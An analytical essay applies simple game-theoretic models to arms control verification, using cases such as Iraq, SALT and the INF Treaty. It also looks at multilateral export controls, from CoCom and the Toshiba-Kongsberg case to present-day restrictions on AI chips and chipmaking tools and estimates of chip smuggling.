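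Egel and Vaynman take almost the opposite view in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021). They point out that the ABM Treaty survived the radar violation, and that the two countries agreed on the INF Treaty before it was resolved. They also argue that an agreement can still provide useful information while one side is breaking it. Their example is the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States had doubted Russia's compliance since at least 2010, but the flights still helped it deal with Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014, and it could share what it learned without exposing its own intelligence sources.

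B's best response depends on the size of the violation. B's payoff of 0.6 for waiting assumes that A breaks out completely. If A commits a small violation that leaves B with 2.3 instead of 2.5, B would lose another 1.3 by ending the agreement and starting a race. B is better off staying in, and A knows this. If B can respond only by leaving, A can commit one small violation after another, as long as none is bad enough to make B give up the agreement.

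B needs a response to small violations that makes B lose less than the 0.2 it would lose by tolerating them, but makes A lose more than it gains from the violation. Egel and Vaynman want treaties to include such responses, and they cite the "snapback" clause in the Iran nuclear deal, which let the other parties restore sanctions without leaving the deal. Imposing a smaller penalty is easier than ending a treaty, but a determined violator may accept the penalty, as Iran seems to have done when European governments used the clause in 2025.

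Both sides of this argument want governments to plan their responses before a violation happens. Dodge wants Congress to demand a list of likely violations and concrete consequences before approving a treaty. When the United States signed the ABM Treaty, its officials thought an illegal radar was very unlikely because they would almost certainly detect one. Koch and colleagues admit that a government may not want to be seen preparing for a partner to cheat. But the preparations can deter cheating only if the partner knows about them.

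## Why do states refuse the inspections that would deter cheating?

A planned response deters a state from cheating only if the state expects its rival to find out, and inspections are often the surest way to find out. States often refuse inspections, and Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the other things inspectors see. Someone who checks a military base for forbidden missiles, for example, also learns how to attack the base.

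### Who moves, and what monitoring reveals

Their model has a state, A, that might arm and a rival, B, that might monitor it. (The paper uses the letters the other way round.) The two are dividing something they both want, such as territory or influence, which is worth 1 in each period. Every period runs in the same order:

1. B either acts against A or offers it a share. Acting can mean an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up, and it ends the game in a costly conflict.
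2. A opens or closes itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. If A rejects it, conflict follows.
3. If A accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in arming. This costs k and succeeds with probability λ.
4. If A succeeds, B learns of it at once and must offer A more from then on to avoid a conflict. If A tries and fails, B finds out with probability τ, which is higher when A is open.

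Letting inspectors in may also change what each side would get from a conflict. Inspectors can recruit spies, choose targets or notice weak units, so B may do better, and A worse, than if A had stayed closed.

Without a deal, A arms and keeps inspectors out, and B either tolerates this or starts a conflict. A keeps inspectors out because they would weaken it in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out that A is not trying to hide its arming here, since B already expects it. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a state has forbidden weapons.

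### The least monitoring that deters

In a deal, A agrees not to arm and B offers it a larger share in return. A has no reason to cheat if

β[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ −k + βλ × (gain from arming)

The right-hand side is what A can expect from one secret attempt to arm. A gives up k now and succeeds with probability λ. The gain from arming is what A could get once armed minus what it would get if B caught it. The discount factor β applies to this gain because it comes one period later.

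The left-hand side is what A puts at risk. G is the value that the deal saves by avoiding a conflict or the cost of arming. It is also the most that B can offer A as a reward, because B would leave any deal that gave it less than it could get without one. A loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, which has probability λ, or if the attempt fails and B detects it, which has probability τ(1 − λ). (The paper writes δ for β and S for G.)

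Take β = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2 and G = 2. If A would gain 6 from arming, an attempt is worth −0.2 + 0.095 × 6 = 0.37 to A and puts 0.19 + 1.71τ at risk, so A complies if τ is at least about 0.11. If A would gain 12, an attempt is worth 0.94, and τ must be at least about 0.44 for A to comply.

Doubling the gain thus quadruples the monitoring B needs, because monitoring only has to offset the gain above about 4. At or below that level, the cost of arming and the loss of the reward would deter A without any monitoring.

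This minimum is the transparency requirement. It works like the deterrence threshold in the simpler game, except that B can also make compliance more attractive by offering A a larger share. If B's own spies and satellites meet the requirement, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise, a deal requires A to allow inspections.

### The most monitoring a state can accept

Once A has opened up, B may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, and it cannot bind itself not to use what its inspectors have learned. B must therefore get at least as much from the deal as it would get from a conflict with an open A. A must get at least as much as it would by expelling the inspectors and then arming. No offer can satisfy both unless

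1 + βX − k + β[λY + (1 − λ)Z] ≤ 1/(1 − β)

Here X is what B would get from a conflict with an open A, Y is what A would get once armed, and Z is what A would get without a deal. The right-hand side is the total value the two states can divide, now and in the future. The 1 on the left is the value of the current period, which is included because A can break the deal only after accepting that period's offer.

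X rises as inspectors learn more, so this condition caps the monitoring that A can accept. The cap is the security requirement.

With β = 0.95, the whole future is worth 20. Suppose a conflict with a closed A would give B 13 and A 5, and destroy the other 2. Inspections can then add at most 1.6 to B's conflict payoff if arming would gain A 6, and at most 1.0 if it would gain A 12. The table assumes that inspections raise B's conflict payoff and lower A's by the same amount, which is proportional to τ.

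| Gain from arming | What perfect monitoring would add to B's conflict payoff | Least τ that deters A | Most τ that A can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 11% | 100% |
| 6 | 3 | 13% | 54% |
| 12 | 1 | 46% | 100% |
| 12 | 3 | 53% | 34% |

In the last row, B needs a 53% chance of detection to trust A, but A cannot safely allow more than 34%. They make no deal, although one would save them 2. (The least τ is slightly higher than before in some rows because inspections weaken A and so make arming more attractive to it.)

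How much inspectors learn by accident depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making bomb material with a ban on turning it into bombs. Inspectors check the first ban by visiting a few large plants, but they might need to search many military bases to check the second, looking for a small activity that resembles testing ordinary explosives. A country with a free press and privately owned factories also has fewer secrets to lose than one where the army owns the factories and the government hides the state of the economy.

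The 2015 Iran deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics saw this as a gap. Coe and Vaynman reply that easy access to the bases would have given the United States targets for a future attack, so Iran might have refused any deal that included it.

Coe and Vaynman also solve a version in which both states can arm and both can be monitored. It gives similar results, except that a deal fails if inspections are too dangerous for either side.

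### If inspectors learned nothing else

In the model, if inspectors could learn only whether A was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly B could respond. With perfect monitoring, A could arm no faster by cheating than it could without a deal, and B would know at once and respond no more slowly. The deal therefore makes neither side militarily worse off, and it saves both money. In the example, A could gain at most 15 by arming, because it already has 5 of the 20. Even with a temptation that large, a deal needs a τ of only 0.61.

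If this is right, fear of cheating alone never prevents an agreement. But the result depends on several assumptions, some of which fail for the weapons that matter most.

One assumption is that each period is short, so A is unlikely to finish arming before B finds out. If A had an even chance of success within one period, an attempt to gain 12 would be worth 5.5 to it and it could lose at most 1.9, so even perfect monitoring would not deter it. A state that already had plutonium metal, and so was only days from having bomb parts, might be in this position if inspectors reported monthly.

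Another assumption is that A can make monitoring perfect by giving inspectors enough access. This is plausible for a factory that inspectors can watch continuously, but much less so for weapons or material that A made before the inspectors arrived, as with the uranium that stayed hidden in Syria for years.

The model also assumes that a newly armed state reveals its success to get better terms. The Soviet Union instead kept its biological weapons secret, giving up the bargaining power it could have gained by revealing them. If a state hides its success, B has to detect completed violations as well as attempts.

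Coe and Vaynman leave out false alarms and the cost of inspections, and argue that modest amounts of either would not change their results. They agree that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, and that very expensive monitoring could prevent one. Inspections usually cost little compared with arming, so ignoring that cost is probably their safest assumption.

### Iraq, 1990–2003

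Iraq had given other governments good reason to distrust it. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein moved his nuclear work underground and told his scientists to avoid foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a history of the attempts to disarm Iraq. By January 1986 the scientists had separated uranium isotopes. The same history dates the first Israeli reports of secret enrichment to 1989, two years before the Gulf War exposed the programme.

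In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council barred Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 km. As Arms Control Today explains, the resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the lifting of sanctions to its disarmament. The IAEA was to check the nuclear programme, and a new commission, UNSCOM, the rest.

Saddam had his stocks destroyed in secret and declared only what he thought the inspectors already knew. In 1995 his son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had ordered the crash effort to build a bomb in 1990, defected after a family dispute. Outsiders learned of much that Iraq had concealed, including most of its biological weapons programme, only after he defected.

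By 1996 Iraq had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence agencies still concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that it was pursuing such weapons. They had little direct evidence, but Iraq had been so good at concealment that they did not expect to find much.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors could have settled whether Iraq was hiding weapons only by going where Saddam was most vulnerable. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. In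 recordings captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting another request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

A neutral inspectorate could keep a state's military secrets from its rivals by reporting only whether the state was complying. But a state might not trust such an inspectorate, since the CIA used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq.

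*Sanctions with Inspectors* argues instead that Iraq behaved as it did mainly because Saddam came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread". Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes the same problem, in which new admissions and continued denial both made it unlikely that sanctions would be lifted. By 1998 the Clinton administration had made it known that sanctions would last as long as Saddam was in power.

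In the model, this corresponds to B never granting the reward. The left-hand side of the deterrence condition is then zero, so no level of monitoring makes compliance worthwhile for a state that wants to arm. Even a state that has given up its weapons has little reason to admit inspectors if passing their tests changes nothing.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not threatened the regime, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive ones and there would have been no war. Their explanation fits Iraq's obstruction at palaces and security offices very well, but the evidence about sanctions makes their conclusion hard to accept, because Iraq also needed a reason to believe that cooperation would be rewarded.

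### Warships, but not armies or aircraft

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships in the Washington and London treaties of 1922 and 1930 but failed to limit armies or air forces. The naval treaties included no inspections. A battleship took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspaper readers could count the ships under construction. The British Admiralty wrote in 1921 that "it would not be long" before it heard of a new battleship or submarine.

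The Admiralty accepted that it might miss a small excess in a ship's tonnage but expected to notice a large one. It was probably too confident, as the overweight *Bismarck* later showed, but one oversized battleship was much less dangerous than several secret ones.

Armies and air forces were harder to monitor from outside, because countries with conscription could call up large numbers of trained men and factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. France wanted any limits on these forces to be checked by inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how little war material it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and inspections would have shown the French that the promise was worth little. American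 officials worried that Japan would learn too much from inspections about the defences of the Philippines.

Coe and Vaynman take the Allied inspections in Germany as evidence that inspectors could have monitored land and air forces well enough. British and French officials thought those inspections worked, but the inspectors had missed Krupp's tank designs. Even if Britain had agreed to inspections, they might therefore have achieved less than Coe and Vaynman suggest.

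The powers could also have banned all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones. Coe and Vaynman mention this possibility in a footnote and concede that their model leaves out such limits, which make monitoring easier but deprive civilians of something useful.

### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 to 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans and British wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet Union accepted that inspections might be needed but wanted them to be voluntary. It objected that inspectors on compulsory visits would collect information unrelated to the ban, which was "in short, espionage".

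According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year by early 1963, while Washington was asking for seven. The governments also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors on foreign territory.

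That outcome fits the model, but the small gap between the two numbers fits it less well. If Khrushchev could tolerate three visits a year, four more would probably not have ruined Soviet security. Whether the extra four mattered for deterrence depends on how many tremors looked suspicious. With 20 a year, seven random visits would have had a 35% chance of catching a single hidden test, compared with 15% for three visits. With 100 a year, the chances would have been 7% and 3%, both too low to deter a state with the payoffs used earlier.

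Daley sees the numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government should accept. For example, a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be fairly easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Both sides used real science, but they could not use it to decide how much risk to take.

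Soviet leaders rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual reconnaissance flights, calling it a cover for spying, but in 1959 they accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they had few military secrets to protect. American proposals are harder to interpret because, as Coe and Vaynman note, Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and look unreasonable.

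### From the missile freeze to SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately had doubts too, because inspectors might learn how American warheads were designed to get past defences.

In SALT I, signed in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers and relied on satellites instead of inspectors. The negotiators chose launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines but not the missiles inside. Coe and Vaynman think better satellites made the agreement possible, because each side could check the other from space without letting inspectors in.

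Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* gives more weight to a change in the rockets. In 1962 American intelligence could already identify the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but the space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had become larger and took off from well-known sites with extensive support buildings. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence could easily tell the two apart.

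These explanations support each other, since a satellite picture of a silo is useful only if a silo looks different from a space-launch pad. The freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, a problem no satellite could solve. By the 1970s the two arsenals were roughly equal, so the comparison cannot show that better monitoring alone made SALT I possible.

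### A scanner at the factory gate

The INF Treaty covered small missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night and evade satellites, so both sides needed inspectors. The United States at first wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere", which critics called the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. Soviet officials expected American inspectors to study weapons that the treaty did not cover. American officials came to fear the same from Soviet inspectors, and the CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

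One Soviet plant made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had identical first stages. If inspectors opened every canister that left the plant, they would learn the design of the SS-25. American engineers instead developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate. It measured the second stage through the canister, which was enough to tell the missiles apart without revealing the details of the SS-25.

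Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less dangerous. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about inspections of conventional forces, Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, warned that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the poor condition of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders outvoted him. They had concluded that inspections would embarrass the army but have little effect on the balance of power. Soviet negotiators later offered to let inspectors inside missile plants, which was more than the Americans wanted.

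Some of Coe and Vaynman's best evidence is the contrast between the failed talks of 1980–83 and the successful ones of 1985–87. The scanner reduced what inspectors would learn without making inspections useless, and an agreement followed. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds. He wanted agreements with the United States and more control over his own military, so he had reasons apart from the scanner to decide that inspections were safe. Much of the evidence for American second thoughts also dates from 1987, near the end of the second round, so the contrast between the rounds is less clear than it first appears.

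The treaty's inspections were to end after a set period. Vaynman and Volpe see this as a way to limit what inspectors could learn over the years. The end of inspections also meant that American intelligence had to find later Russian violations on its own.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure reflects the importance of the cases, but it doesn't measure how much of the money safer inspections would have saved.

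### When civilian and military technology look alike

The gate scanner worked because a simple measurement could distinguish the two missiles. Vaynman and Volpe ask how often technology makes this possible. They judge 24 kinds of military technology, all with some civilian use, by two features.

The first feature is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. This depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. When the uses look alike, B needs more monitoring to detect a violation, which in the model raises the minimum needed to deter A. The second feature is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When its use is widespread, inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement, which in the model lowers the maximum monitoring that A can accept.

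| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970: no agreements |

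Nuclear technology shows why the need for close inspection should be considered separately from how much else inspectors would learn. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check. But nuclear plants are expensive and stand apart from most other military and industrial activity, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear plants. They did not mention wider military risks, and they saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

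Both problems arose with anti-satellite weapons, and three rounds of talks that began in 1978 failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. During the talks, the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was harmless but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. By the 1980s satellites also supported a wide range of military and commercial activity, and a 1984 Reagan administration report warned that inspections could disclose information at "an unacceptable risk".

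Because some technologies changed over time, Vaynman and Volpe count 29 cases. They find strong support for their theory in 23 and moderate support in one, the ban on biological weapons, which states agreed to without any system for verifying it. The other five are neutral. The same researchers judged both the technologies and the outcomes, which weakens this evidence. They also count the absence of limits on motor vehicles as strong support, though a simpler explanation is that no government wanted to give them up.

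Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to combine both problems, because its purpose may be visible only in the code and the same systems will have uses throughout the economy. Daley is somewhat more hopeful about monitoring the computers that train AI. A large data centre is conspicuous and uses a lot of power, but it may do commercial, intelligence and military work on the same chips, and records of that work could reveal how quickly a country can expand its AI programme. Better analysis would help a monitor find a forbidden training run in those records, but also extract secrets from them. A state that expects this may hand over less data as its rival's analysts improve.

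## Why do exporters break agreements to withhold technology?

States that agree to withhold a technology from a rival are usually allies, so they have less to fear from one another's inspectors than the Soviet Union did from American inspectors. They still have a reason to cheat, because a buyer that everyone else has refused will pay well.

Suppose 17 states agree not to sell a certain machine to a hostile country. One of them can secretly sell it at a profit of 10. The machine makes the hostile country stronger, so each of the 17 members loses security worth 3. The seller still gains 10 − 3 = 7, but the other 16 together lose 48, so the group loses 41.

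If every member made one such sale, each would earn 10 and lose 17 × 3 = 51. All of them would be better off if nobody sold, but each gains 7 by selling, whatever the others do. This is the prisoner's dilemma with 17 players instead of two.

Late discovery is a bigger problem in export agreements than in arms control. A state that discovers a rival's hidden missiles can build its own, but the other suppliers cannot take back a machine that is running in the buyer's factory. Unless they find out before delivery, they can only punish the seller. If they catch one seller in four, the punishment has to cost the seller at least 28, nearly three times its profit, to cancel the gain of 7.

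Members may also disagree about who should pay to prevent a sale. A member that would lose 3 from the sale won't pay the seller 7 to refuse it. Three such members would lose 9 between them, so they would gain by sharing the payment, but each would rather leave it to the others. A member that would lose 20 would do best to pay the whole 7 itself, and the others would benefit without paying.

The company that makes the sale keeps the profit and bears almost none of the harm to national security, so it is more tempted to sell than its government is. A government that wants the business can therefore let the agreement fail without selling anything itself, by not checking licence applications carefully.

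### When another supplier would sell anyway

So far we have assumed that the buyer can't get the machine if the seller refuses. If another supplier would take the order, refusing protects nobody, because the buyer gets the machine anyway. The table compares an ordinary member, which loses 3 from the sale, with a member that loses 20.

| Member's own security loss | Would another supplier sell? | Payoff from refusing | Payoff from selling | Gain from selling |
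|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | Yes | −3 | 7 | 10 |
| 20 | No | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 20 | Yes | −20 | −10 | 10 |

Suppose a member earns 10 from selling a technology and loses s in security if the buyer gets it. If r is the chance that someone else would sell it anyway, the member's net gain from selling is 10 − s(1 − r). The member with the most to lose, for which s = 20, would not sell if it were the only supplier, but it gains from selling once r passes 50%.

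An agreement to withhold technology is harder to keep when more members can supply it. If 16 other members could each make the machine, and each had a 10% chance of breaking the agreement, the chance that at least one would sell would be 81%. With two other suppliers, it would be 19%. An agreement among a few makers of something very hard to copy is therefore much easier to keep than one about ordinary machine tools.

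American exporters argued throughout the Cold War that when allies sell the same goods, an American refusal only takes business away from American producers. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* makes the same complaint and cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that the controls cost US exporters $9.3 billion a year. The argument is sound when a real substitute exists, but it is easy to abuse, since a firm that wants a licence can nearly always point to a foreign product that looks similar. That product may be worse, or its maker may be unable to supply many.

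### How CoCom kept its members in line

The United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in 1949 to keep military and advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* describes it as a gentlemen's understanding among the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It had 17 members at its largest.

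Every CoCom member had to agree before an item went on the common list. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the East could ask for an exception, but any other member could veto the request. The veto lowered r because a government that turned down an order could expect that no other member would openly approve the same sale.

The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* found that member governments interpreted the list's technical limits differently and that some spent too little on enforcement. When companies were unsure whether the list covered a product, American ones tended to refuse the order or ask for a licence, while foreign ones were more likely to ship it. These differences had much the same effect as cheating, though they were not cheating in the strict sense.

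According to Mastanduno's *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (1990), the United States and Western Europe also disagreed about how much they could earn from trade with the East, how useful it was to restrict that trade, and how, if at all, the trade was related to security. In the example's terms, the Europeans saw a bigger profit and a smaller loss. American officials usually wanted a longer list of restricted exports.

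Western Europe and Japan at first went along with American export controls because they were recovering from the war and depended on American money. In the 1951 Battle Act, Congress threatened to cut off aid to any country that sold prohibited goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents never carried out the threat. In the 1980s, when the allies no longer needed aid and had advanced industries of their own, the United States relied more on access to its technology as leverage. It offered neutral countries easier licensing if they adopted controls like CoCom's.

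Martin (2011), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, describes this as the usual pattern when states impose economic sanctions together. One state takes the lead, the others have an incentive to free-ride on its efforts, and the leader wins them over with threats or side payments. In her book *Coercive cooperation*, she tests the idea on 99 cases since 1945 and concludes that the leader must make its commitment credible, and that working through an international institution and accepting costs of its own both help. The last point fits the model, because a leader that sells what it asks others to withhold gives them good reason to think r is high.

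Threats could also provoke defiance. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from using American technology in a gas pipeline from Siberia. European governments told the firms to honour their contracts, and Washington gave up after five months. Mastanduno's history of CoCom, *Economic Containment*, treats the pipeline dispute as a rejection of economic warfare, and the rest of the decade as an American struggle to strengthen the narrower system of controls.

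CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. It has 42 members but, as SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) points out, no binding rules. Members agree on a list of goods to control, and each decides for itself what to license. If one member refuses a sale of the most sensitive items and another later approves essentially the same sale, the second is supposed to notify the others but doesn't need their permission.

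Wassenaar's notice lets members see who undercut them, but only after the sale. Wassenaar also has no declared target, and Russia is a member, so the states that most want to restrict sales to Russia need its consent to change the control list. The SAIS Observer attributes Wassenaar's weakness more to the loss of a shared threat than to its rules. This is probably right, since CoCom had no legal means of enforcement either.

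### Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom's best-known violation involved two respectable companies in allied countries. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, shipped eight large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled them. The four most advanced machines could move a cutting tool along nine axes, which allowed them to carve the complex curves of large ship propellers. The contract was worth about $17 million.

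CoCom's rules forbade the sale. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese authorities that it was exporting a simpler model, which the rules allowed, and Kongsberg similarly misdescribed its controllers to the Norwegian authorities. Neither government seems to have known the truth, so neither was cheating.

The deal stayed secret for about three years until an insider revealed it, as happened with the Soviet biological weapons programme. In December 1985 Hitori Kumagai, who had worked on the deal for a small Japanese trading company, described it in a letter to CoCom. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial and closed the matter. The United States pressed them with further evidence, and newspapers reported the story in spring 1987. Japanese police made arrests that May, more than four years after the first delivery.

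American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarines. A propeller with rough or uneven blades forms bubbles that collapse noisily, and American forces relied on this noise to track Soviet submarines at long range. Some members of Congress estimated that restoring the American lead would cost as much as $30 billion.

The claim that Toshiba Machine's exports made Soviet submarines quieter was hard to prove. The Soviet navy had already put quieter submarines into service in the late 1970s, before the company delivered anything. Propellers are only one source of noise, and Soviet designers were also isolating engines from the hull. The American naval officer John Walker had been selling Moscow secrets since the late 1960s, and these probably revealed how easily the United States could follow Soviet submarines, which gave the Soviets another reason to make them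 quieter. Toshiba's machines may well have made good propellers quicker and cheaper to produce, but they cannot have started the improvement.

Norwegian investigators also found that firms in other CoCom countries, including France, had sold advanced machine tools to the Soviet Union. If those machines could do the same job as Toshiba's, Toshiba would have lost the contract by keeping to the agreement, and the American navy would have been little safer.

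The legal penalties in Japan were very light. The time limit for prosecuting the main sale had expired, so a Tokyo court convicted two managers in 1988 over later shipments instead. It suspended their sentences and fined Toshiba Machine two million yen (about $16,000), roughly a thousandth of the contract's value. Japan also barred the company from exporting to the communist bloc for a year and raised the maximum prison term for such offences.

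American pressure hurt more. Toshiba's chairman and president both resigned in July 1987, soon after members of Congress smashed one of the company's radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate voted to ban imports of all Toshiba products, but American firms that depended on Toshiba parts lobbied against this, and the 1988 law was narrower. For three years, it barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market and their parent companies from US government contracts.

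*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) cites the episode as evidence that CoCom suffered from mistrust and violations even though conditions strongly favoured cooperation. That is a fair reading, but a single case cannot show how often firms cheated, and this one might have stayed hidden for much longer without Kumagai's letter.

### The allies and the machines that make chips

Today's closest equivalent to CoCom restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The United States restricted both in October 2022. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment. They coordinated these with the United States, but each country decides which export licences to grant.

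For the most advanced equipment, r is close to zero. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, and it has never shipped one to China. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are a harder case because Japanese firms also make them and Chinese firms are trying to. The Netherlands has limited exports of some DUV machines since 2023 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

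Many in Congress want the allies to go further. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. Otherwise, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. This is the threat the leader makes in Martin's model, and it resembles the pipeline dispute of 1982.

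The Dutch have a lot to lose. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year, Stanciuc reports, and the company's finance chief argues that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, restraint now would raise r later, when Chinese factories could buy from a domestic supplier not bound by any agreement.

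At a meeting on 30 November, ministers from Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". In early December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced that he would appeal directly to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). The allies are openly disagreeing about where the limit should lie rather than cheating on it.

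American policy has made the threat less persuasive. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for selling China Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip just below the latest generation, which it had previously refused by default. The exporter would have to route the chips through the United States and pay a 25% tariff. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could get almost a million H200s this way, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Actual sales may be far lower, because Beijing has discouraged its firms from buying foreign chips.

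A Dutch official could reasonably ask why ASML should give up Chinese orders while Nvidia seeks them. U.S. officials can answer that a chip gives China a fixed amount of computing power, while a chipmaking machine lets it produce more chips for years. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but a country leading export controls will still find it easier to persuade allies if its own companies give up sales too.

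### Buyers and traders who agreed to nothing

Smuggling would be a problem even if the suppliers agreed on everything. China never promised to do without American chips, and selling them is legal there. A trader who ships them to China may break American law or the law of a transit country, but neither the trader nor the Chinese company that buys them is breaking an agreement between states.

Export controls make smuggling profitable by raising the price of chips in China, and the profit grows as the controls tighten. Smuggled chips resell for about one and a half to two times the original price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In one reported case, a trader handled an order of roughly 2,000 chips that would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer and sold for $103 million.

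If the authorities caught one such trader in four, a penalty of about $212 million would cancel the $53 million gain. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) says that several cases from 2024 could each have brought penalties of over $200 million, so American law comes close to allowing a large enough penalty. But the money is hard to collect when the trader is a shell company abroad, and smugglers routinely use such companies. Some have also labelled their shipments as tea or toys.

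The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls, has few people and little money to do so. CNAS estimates that smugglers earned about $140 million from three reported cases, while the bureau's annual enforcement budget was $55 million.

### How many chips get through?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers have to infer the total from the cases that came to light.

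| Source | Period | Low | Middle | High | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 chips | 140,000 chips | Several hundred thousand chips | Simulation of two smuggling routes |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 290,000 H100-equivalents | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 1.6 million H100-equivalents | Known diversions scaled up, averaged with an estimate of resales in China |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The unit matters because newer chips are more powerful, so the same number of smuggled chips can provide much more computing power for training and running AI systems.

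To estimate chip smuggling to China, CNAS, an American think tank, modelled small purchases through shell companies and large ones by cloud firms that serve as fronts. It based the size and number of orders on news reports where it could. As a rough check, it found 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it warns that this figure is probably unreliable. Its middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%.

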